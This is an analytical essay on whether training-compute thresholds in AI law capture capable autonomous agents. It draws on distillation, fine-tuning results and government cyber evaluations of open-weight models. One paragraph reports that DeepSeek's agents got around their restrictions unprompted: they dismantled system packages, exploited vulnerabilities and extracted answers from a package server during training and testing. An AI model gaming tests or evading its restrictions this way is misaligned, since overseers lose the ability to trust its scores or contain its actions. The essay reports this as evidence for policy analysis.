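Epoch AI's main example is a pair of OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while o1 at its high setting scored 77 per cent. On the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that adding the same amount of compute to pre-training would have made almost no difference.

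Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. If o1 started from a better base model, the training contributed less than the comparison suggests. Both examples also combine the effects of new weights and longer answers.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (October 2026) reports that American developers use more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Doing this much reinforcement learning may take a developer over a compute threshold, but a developer that copies the results through distillation can avoid most of the computation.

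### Does fine-tuning only bring out abilities the model already has?

A common argument for ignoring fine-tuning is that it adjusts existing abilities without adding general ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, say this is generally accepted for most cases. They cite studies of models' internals from 2023 and 2024, which found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened or lightly modified mechanisms from pre-training. They estimate that fine-tuning needs about 14 per cent as much compute as the original training to produce a statistically significant improvement in a model's pre-training performance, and that even then the improvement is only about 2 per cent.

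DeepSeek's results partly support this view. The model learns from a question only if at least one of its answers is right. If it has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, it will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 15 per cent of the time, but with a 0.01 per cent chance it almost never will. DeepSeek says that V3's pre-training data contained a lot of reasoning, including answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

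Factual knowledge changed little too. DeepSeek built R1 by adding worked examples and more reinforcement learning to the method it had used for R1-Zero. R1's rating in programming contests was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero, but on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1 per cent and R1-Zero 30.3 per cent.

But the studies from 2023 and 2024 came before large-scale reasoning training, and the estimate of 2 per cent concerns general performance. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points on a mathematics test from training that used a few per cent as much compute as its pre-training. As a model improves, it can also become able to solve problems that it couldn't solve at the start, so the base model's first attempts don't set a fixed limit.

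Even if training only made a model's existing abilities more reliable, it would let an agent finish many long jobs that it used to fail. On a job with 20 steps that must all go right, an agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time finishes the job 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 82 per cent of the time.

The claim is therefore a reasonable guide to where fine-tuning works best, namely on tasks the model can already sometimes do, but it is a poor reason to assume that a fine-tuned model is no more dangerous than its base model.

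R1 also shows that better reasoning doesn't automatically produce a better agent. The model could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek reported no large improvement over V3 on software engineering. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on real software tasks because each attempt takes a long time to evaluate.

### Small models trained as software agents

Developers have since trained small models directly on software work. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests.

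*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a study at the chip company Nvidia, trained three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder series. It used supervised fine-tuning on the output of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger Alibaba model with 480 billion parameters.

The teacher first worked on about 180,000 software tasks without being able to run any code. It read files, found the likely cause of the problem and wrote a fix. This is much easier to do at scale because the researchers don't have to set up each project to run. The teacher produced more than a million records of attempts. The researchers removed those in which it broke the rules, changed nothing or misused its tools, and kept two records for each of 150,000 tasks.

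They then trained the students on about 13,000 more records from projects where the teacher could run code and tests. They kept the unsuccessful attempts in this smaller set. The table compares the finished agents, called SWE-Hero, with two earlier sets of agents trained by supervised fine-tuning. Scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
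|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 10.6 | 16.4 | 20.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 19.0 | 26.8 | 34.4 |
| SWE-Hero | 52.7 | 60.8 | 62.2 |

The teacher scored 69.6 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter student reached about three-quarters of that, and the 32-billion-parameter student reached almost nine-tenths. Reinforcement learning had produced lower scores at 32 billion parameters, such as the DeepSWE agent's 42.2 per cent.

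The closest available comparison without this training is Qwen3-14B, which scored 17.3 per cent in the same scaffold. It belongs to a different Qwen generation from the students, so the gap of more than 40 points is only a rough measure of what the training added. The records with running code allow a cleaner comparison. Training on them raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 46.8 to 52.7 per cent and the 14-billion-parameter agent's from 54.5 to 60.8 per cent.

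Comparisons between research groups are less reliable, partly because the groups use different scaffolds. *SWE-Master* (2026), which also trains software agents, notes that scaffold design significantly affects these scores. The benchmark's projects are also public, so the models may have seen some of the code and fixes during pre-training.

The training needed very little compute. Even if every record had filled the 128,000-token limit and the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on all of them three times, the fine-tuning would have taken about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a quarter of 1 per cent of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and too little to trigger even the fallback version of the one-third rule. Renting that much compute would cost about $16,000 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. The finished model is almost certainly below the threshold too, since a model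 of its size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach it, three and a half times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

The students scored much closer to their teacher when neither could run code. In that setting, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 57.7 per cent and the teacher 59.4. Being able to run code raised the teacher's score by 10.2 points but the student's by only 4.5. On a similar test covering other programming languages, the gains were 10.4 points for the teacher and 1.9 for the student.

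The student had therefore learned to write plausible fixes better than it had learned to use feedback. This is a serious weakness in an agent, because long jobs depend on noticing mistakes and recovering from them. The training data had few records with running code, which may partly explain the weakness, and more of them might narrow the gap. Still, the student solved 44.1 per cent of the tasks in other languages after training only on Python, so it had learned more than skills specific to Python.

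### Learning from probabilities or from text

Ludwig and colleagues' students learned from text that the teacher had written. A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose both models have read "The bug is in the" and the teacher gives "parser" a probability of 60 per cent, "lexer" 30 per cent and all other tokens 10 per cent. The student's loss is then

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of the student's probability)

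where the sum covers every possible next token. The student learns that "lexer" was a good second guess. If it sees only the teacher's text, it learns from a single token, probably "parser". Many samples of text would eventually give the same information as the probabilities, but the student would need much more data.

The two methods also require different access to the teacher. A developer normally needs the teacher's weights or its owner's cooperation to get the full probabilities, while anyone who can use the teacher can get its text.

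Fine-tuning and distillation are both well established. DistilBERT, an early language model trained on the output probabilities of a larger teacher model, kept 97 per cent of the teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, according to Epoch AI. Training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used distillation to train the smaller models in its Llama 4 series, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

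Text from a strong reasoning model can be especially useful for training a smaller one. Hindustan Times cites a study in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. DeepSeek also found that distilled small models did better than small models trained with the same reinforcement learning as R1, according to the *Brief analysis*. Without examples from a stronger model, a small model may never find some of the solutions those examples contain.

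### The full compute account

A complete account of the compute behind a distilled model has three parts:

full compute = student's training + running the teacher to produce data + teacher's training

Suppose a teacher model was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Its owner wants a small programming agent and starts with an 8-billion-parameter student model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens. The teacher attempts 1.5 million programming tasks, using 40,000 tokens on each. The student then trains three times on the best 500,000 records of these attempts.

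| Part of the account | FLOP | Share of the total | Counts for the student under the European rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training | 5 × 10^25 | 99.0% | No |
| Student's pre-training | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.95% | Yes |
| Producing the data | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.05% | Yes, unless the data is public |
| Student's fine-tuning | 2.9 × 10^21 | 0.006% | Yes |

The student's own training accounts for about 1 per cent of the total compute. Under the European rules, its provider would report about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, although training the teacher took five times the threshold.

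Running the teacher can take a much larger share of the compute than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. If the student in the example learned from the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training, the teacher would have to process all 10 trillion tokens, which would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the compute of the student's own pre-training.

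But the full total isn't a good measure of the student's ability. The owner probably trained the teacher for other reasons and may use it to train many students, so counting all of the teacher's compute for each student could count the same training run several times. It would also treat the student as at least as capable as its teacher, and the SWE-Hero agents were less capable than theirs. Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest that regulators assume a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model.

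### How much have Chinese developers gained from distillation?

The most important real-world case is the dispute over whether Chinese developers have built competitive models by training them on the outputs of American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) says that a report Anthropic published on 10 September attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models.

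A Reuters article in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, puts the September total at nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, while Hindustan Times reports more than 180 million.

Nearly 200 million exchanges is about 250 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment with the small mathematics model. But one software task can take an agent dozens of exchanges. At 40 exchanges per task, the total would cover about 5 million tasks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that MiniMax's and Alibaba's campaigns both focused on software work, and that Alibaba's also targeted long tasks. These skills matter most for autonomous agents.

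Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the counts and attributions are its own. Collecting an exchange also doesn't prove that a developer trained on it, or that the training helped. But according to Exame, the FBI and two other US agencies also said, two days before the September report, that six Chinese companies had been systematically using American models in this way since 2024.

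Moonshot has rejected suggestions that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot said this before Anthropic published its September report, so it wasn't responding to that report. The two claims could both be partly true, since a better architecture and better training data can each improve a model.

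ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times. That suggests Chinese developers consider the technique valuable, although Zhang may have had other reasons to explain the lag this way.

### Did stronger defences slow them down?

If American companies made distillation harder and Chinese progress then slowed, the slowdown would help show how much distillation had contributed. Reports from November 2026 describe something like this, but they rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the timing makes them hard to interpret.

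The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Another source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If so, a developer blocked from distilling some models may just switch to others.

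But a US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. The sources expected it to delay GLM-5.5 further, perhaps into 2027. They also said the interval between Moonshot's major releases could double to a year if the company lost all its overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, up from an earlier estimate of three to six, but it also describes both pressures together. Later delays will therefore be weak evidence of the effect of distillation alone.

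### What is it worth to follow the leaders?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American developers. The estimate of the current lag agrees with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The larger figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation reduces that lead by about half, or 6.5 months.

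The estimate of 13 months is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and by one estimate, better algorithms add the equivalent of another doubling every nine months. Together these amount to roughly an elevenfold increase each year, so a 16-fold advantage would take about 14 months to make up.

It is harder to attribute the recovered months to distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind a leader, because distillation is only one of several ways Chinese developers can gain from following others. They can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, or wait until practice tasks and specialised data become cheaper. Published research, leaks or stolen weights may help them too.

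Epoch AI adds that researchers talk to one another and change jobs, and that knowing something is possible encourages others to attempt it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Chinese developers' own innovations could also explain part of the recovery. ChinaTalk doubts they explain much, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and because good Chinese ideas spread to American companies too. In Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates a smaller gap of three to six months and thinks it could almost double without distillation. If so, distillation shortens the gap by somewhat less than three to six months.

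If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, 6.5 months is worth about a fourfold advantage, since two fourfold increases make 16. On that basis, a developer that follows the leaders and trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP might match one that works alone and uses 1.2 × 10^25. A fourfold advantage is enough to raise a general-purpose model from just below the European threshold to the level of those just above it, but not enough to make up a hundredfold difference in training compute.

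## Have models below the thresholds become autonomous agents?

Models below the thresholds have become autonomous agents by the standards of late 2023, when governments were choosing the thresholds. Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including one that probably used less than 10^25, now finish the kind of long software tasks that the best models of that time nearly always failed. They still perform worse than today's best models, and the gap tends to be wider on long tasks than on questions with short answers.

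### Which recent models are below the lines?

DeepSeek publishes enough about its models to allow an estimate of their training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, while V4-Pro uses 49 billion and was trained on 33 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Flash and 9.7 × 10^24 for V4-Pro.

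That leaves V4-Pro 3 per cent below the European threshold before any post-training. If post-training added 10 per cent, roughly the share DeepSeek gave for V3.2, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. With the permitted error of 30 per cent, DeepSeek could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold. V4-Pro is far below 10^26 FLOP in any case.

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek launched in September 2026, is further from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute. Post-training would have to take 1.3 times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total past 10^25, so the model is probably below the threshold. This isn't certain, because DeepSeek post-trained it heavily, running millions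 of practice environments at once and distilling more than 40 teacher models into the final one.

Epoch AI publishes training-compute estimates for closed models, with confidence labels. It puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. It also gives a figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which it calls speculative, but has no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

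Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, but when it checked this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on computation at run time.

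### Compute and autonomy side by side

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested open-weight models as agents. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) both use a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

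CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes PortBench, a private test in which an agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

DeepSeek's own comparison uses DeepSWE v1.1, a set of software tasks (not the agent of the same name), and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

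Time-horizon estimates for open-weight models are scarcer. As of May 2026, the update log on METR's results page lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in November 2025. According to a reader's comment under the post *How far behind are open models?*, METR put the model's time horizon at 58 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

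| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Tester, scaffold and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24, pre-training only | DeepSeek's comparison, maximum reasoning effort | DeepSWE 54.4%; Terminal-Bench 4.0 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24, pre-training only | DeepSeek, simple scaffolds, maximum reasoning effort | DeepSWE 74.2%; Terminal-Bench 4.0 31.2% |
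| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, pre-training only | CAISI, ReAct, 1 million weighted tokens | PortBench 43.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26) | METR, scaffold chosen for the model | Time horizon of about 1 hour |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Not in METR's log | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | AISI, 100 million tokens | 11 of 32 network steps on average |
| Kimi K3 | Unknown | UK AISI and CAISI, 100 million tokens | 17 of 32 network steps on average |
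| Most cyber-capable US models, July 2026 | Unknown | UK AISI and CAISI, safeguards off | 28.5 of 32 network steps on average |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | METR, scaffold chosen for the model | Time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | CAISI, ReAct, 1 million weighted tokens | PortBench 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Unknown | DeepSeek's comparison, maximum reasoning effort | DeepSWE 74.0%; Terminal-Bench 4.0 51.8% |

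Few models have both a solid compute estimate and an independent measure of autonomy. Grok-3 has a solid compute estimate, but its autonomy has not been independently measured. The strongest agents, whose autonomy has been measured, lack solid compute estimates, so nobody can use these results to plot how autonomy rises with training compute across the 10^26 threshold.

Training compute is a poor guide to how DeepSeek's own models rank. V4.1-Flash took less than half as much pre-training compute as V4-Pro, yet it beat V4-Pro on DeepSWE by 74.2 to 62.7 per cent and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 31.2 to 12.4. DeepSeek says it changed no post-training algorithms and instead built many more practice tasks and environments. The base model also improved, so post-training does not explain all of the gain.

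Inference compute explains only a modest part of the result. Raising V4.1-Flash's reasoning effort from 25 to the maximum of 100 lifted its DeepSWE score from 66.0 to 74.2 per cent and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

### How far to trust the developer's figures

According to DeepSeek's results, V4.1-Flash matches Claude Opus 5 at fixing software and beats it on an office-automation test, by 54.8 per cent to 50.3. It is far behind Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on ProgramBench, another programming test, where it scored 20.3 per cent against 37.0. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of the same month. DeepSeek also claims that the model can complete over 95 per cent of real-world tasks, which none of these benchmarks could establish.

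An earlier case gives reason to discount such figures. Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark the model could not have seen in training. No comparable government test of V4.1-Flash has appeared, so the best evidence for a strong agent below 10^25 FLOP comes from the model's own developer.

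Some of its agents may also have cheated. DeepSeek cut off internet access and deleted project histories before testing, but it still caught agents taking apart core Ubuntu packages to find weaknesses during a cybersecurity test. During reinforcement learning, agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities and extracted answers from a package server. This makes the scores less reliable, but it shows that agents built on a model probably below 10^25 FLOP got around their restrictions without being asked to. Executive Order 14110 listed evasion of human control among the dangers it was meant to address.

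### What the cyber exercises found

AISI first gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. In AISI's tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

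On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. AISI's headline gap of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long exercises. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so their true ability is probably a little higher.

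Kimi K3 went further, completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders, doesn't penalize setting off alarms, and includes a deliberately built route to the goal.

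One success in ten attempts is also an imprecise measurement, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Attempts can also be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On a real network, however, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

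These assessments don't include training-compute figures for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The two models show what anyone can download, but they can't show on their own that an agent falls below a particular compute threshold. V4-Pro can show this, at least for the 10^26 threshold.

### Why good answers do not guarantee finished jobs

In CAISI's tests, two open models scored close to three leading US models on science questions but well below them on longer work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and V4-Pro 90.4 per cent, while the US models scored between 90.9 and 95.5 per cent. On PortBench, which tests longer work, the two open models scored 41.7 and 43.8 per cent, while the US models scored between 60.7 and 80.1 per cent.

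Part of the contrast comes from GPQA's ceiling, since a model that scores 90 per cent can't be far behind. Comparing odds reduces that effect. GPT-5.5's odds of a right answer were about 2.3 times V4-Pro's on GPQA and about 4.5 times V4-Pro's on PortBench, if the share of PortBench test cases passed is treated as a success rate. PortBench is also private, so some of the remaining contrast may come from GPQA's public questions leaking into training data rather than from the length of PortBench's tasks.

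Length matters because mistakes compound. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of finishing n steps = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes a 100-step job about 37 per cent of the time, while one with 99.5 per cent accuracy per step finishes it 61 per cent of the time. On a test of 200 separate questions, the first would make about two mistakes and the second about one, and most people would call them equal.

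Question-answering also hides the difference because each answer stands alone. A user can ask again, take a vote among several answers or divide the questions among many copies of the model. For that reason, METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

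Feedback changes the arithmetic. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs some of them. The chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step is then

(1 − p) × (1 − share of mistakes repaired)

If it repairs half its mistakes, it finishes the 100 steps 61 per cent of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. Recovery can therefore matter as much as accuracy, but tests of single answers barely measure it. The SWE-Hero students, which gained less than their teacher from being able to run code, were weak at recovery.

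Tests by the security company Irregular fit this account. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model solved none of the long attack scenarios. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on that progress in the remaining steps. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 kept track of the attack, read tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches, but had no verified successes on the hardest set of tasks.

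However, real steps are not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts would all agree on only about 3 per cent of tasks. An agent that always fails a task usually cannot do some part of it, so more time or more attempts will not help much.

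That may be what happened to GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of cybersecurity skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting because a developer could fix a missing skill with targeted fine-tuning.

### How far are open models behind today's frontier?

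Estimates of the lag depend on what the tester measures. Besides AISI's, the table includes several estimates drawn from CAISI's general assessment, scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, DeepSeek's description of V4-Pro, and *How far behind are open models?*, which records when a closed model first reached a given score and when an open model matched it.

| Measure | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
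|---|---|---|---|
| First to reach a benchmark score | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | 4.3 months |
| Reasoning, by the developer's estimate | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Leading models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's combined tests | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI's capability index | Kimi K2 Thinking | o4-mini | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI's capability index | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 8 months |
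| METR's time horizon | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Over 8 months |

The first-to-reach method tends to overstate how far open models lag, because the first model to pass a score often had a lucky run and closed models usually get more runs. Heavy use of public benchmarks makes the lag look shorter, as CAISI's private test suggests. METR's entry, the only one in the table that measures long tasks directly, shows the longest lag, but it is one comparison from 2025.

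The lag of open-weight models is also only a rough substitute for the lag of models below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has open weights but took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, while Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small closed reasoning models, including o4-mini, are probably below 10^25 because of their size. A company could therefore keep a strong sub-threshold agent behind its own interface, where outsiders would learn much less about its training.

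### And behind the frontier of 2023?

The answer is very different when models below the thresholds are compared with the models that lawmakers knew. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed hour-long software tasks less than 5 per cent of the time, while later models did so over 40 per cent of the time. In cybersecurity, the models of 2023 could handle tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience, and models first succeeded at expert tasks in 2025.

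V4-Pro, trained with about 10^25 FLOP, matched a leading model from November 2025 on AISI's short cyber tasks, so it is much more capable than any model available in 2023. V4.1-Flash was trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated compute, but it is far more capable than the 2023 agents that failed to set up a Bitcoin wallet.

The comparison for the 10^26 FLOP threshold has to be hypothetical. When Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold in October 2023, no known model had reached it, so nobody could test what such models could do. The first to reach it in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025.

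Estimates of software progress can still indicate roughly how much training compute it would have taken to match today's smaller models with 2023 methods. In a newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. V4.1-Flash came three years after the executive order. Even at a factor of 2, its 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP with 2023 methods, more than GPT-4 used. At a factor of 10, the equivalent would be over 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

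The break-even rate for 10^26 is about 2.9 a year. Another Epoch AI publication, *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, says models become about three times cheaper to develop each year, which is just above that rate. V4.1-Flash may therefore well be as capable as the models the executive order had in view, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The newsletter itself calls the evidence shoddy, and these rates come from benchmarks in general rather than tests of autonomy.

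### How efficiency helps both followers and leaders

Better methods make a fixed threshold less effective, but they also help the leaders. A follower can reach an old level of ability with less compute, but by then the leader has reached a higher level with the same compute as before. If the guess of a tenfold gain per year is right, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP this year will take 10^25 next year. The same drop would take about seven months if the yearly gain were a factor of 50, and more than three years if it were a factor of 2.

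Algorithmic improvements may help leading developers more than followers. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the benefits of other improvements also grow with scale, a developer with a huge training budget gains more from each one than a small developer does. The experiments were tiny by modern standards, though, so they suggest this pattern but don't establish it for models near the legal thresholds. Better data, including material distilled from stronger models, probably accounts for much of the measured progress, and better data tends to help followers.

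In the cyber results, open models moved closer to the frontier between 2025 and mid-2026, but in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warns that the gap of 4 to 7 months it reports between open and frontier models does not predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

Under a rule based on relative ability, like the European one, a steady lag means that sub-threshold models seldom need the heaviest duties. But if a danger is defined in absolute terms, the lag only gives people time to prepare. AISI treats it as a short window for defenders with access to the best closed models. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw it, ban a user or prevent people from removing its safeguards.

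### Does the base model still set the limit?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the alarming demonstrations came from large models, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge in raising this objection to their own argument. Big Sleep, the Google system they credit as the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability, ran on a frontier or near-frontier model. So did several widely cited agent designs. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to build an elaborate spying operation in late 2025. On this view, scaffolds and extra reasoning bring out abilities the model already has, and oversight of the largest models covers most of the risk.

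The government tests give this objection some support. CAISI ran every model on PortBench with the same simple scaffold and the same budget, and the open models still scored far lower. The larger gpt-oss model gained more than the smaller one from extra reasoning on hard programming problems. Goemans and colleagues expect better base models to gain more from complex scaffolds.

They reply that as the ability available to everyone rises, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the best results still need a frontier model. This is persuasive for tasks of fixed difficulty. Breaking into a small company's neglected network does not get harder when a better model comes out, and Kimi K3's one complete attack suggests that downloadable models are starting to reach that level. The argument is less persuasive for well-defended targets, whose owners can use the newest models too. Kimi K3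 never ran arbitrary code in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

The objection also relies on a close link between a base model's strength and its training compute. A scaffold may need a strong model, but training one takes less compute than it did when Big Sleep appeared in 2024. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as Google's best model of March 2025.

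## Could regulators count the additions in FLOP?

Regulators could count the compute added by a developer's further training, and laws in force already include most of it. Scaffolds and run-time computation are harder to count because neither adds a fixed amount for a given model. Several proposals therefore multiply a model's training compute by an allowance for these additions, or lower the threshold to account for them. There is little evidence for the allowances, and combining them could put hundreds of small models in a class meant for the most advanced.

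### Four adjustments to the total

Pistillo and Villalobos made the most detailed proposal, written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. It has a separate adjustment for each of four techniques.

A regulator would add fine-tuning compute to the count only if it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one run or across several. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, fine-tuning using 14 per cent of that amount would leave the count at 9 × 10^24, while 16 per cent would raise it to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the European threshold.

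The 15 per cent figure comes from a formula rather than from experiments with fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos used DeepMind's 2022 scaling law and assumed that a model's loss falls with compute to the power 0.15. The loss varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they looked for a fall of 2 per cent, which would be statistically significant:

extra compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 per cent

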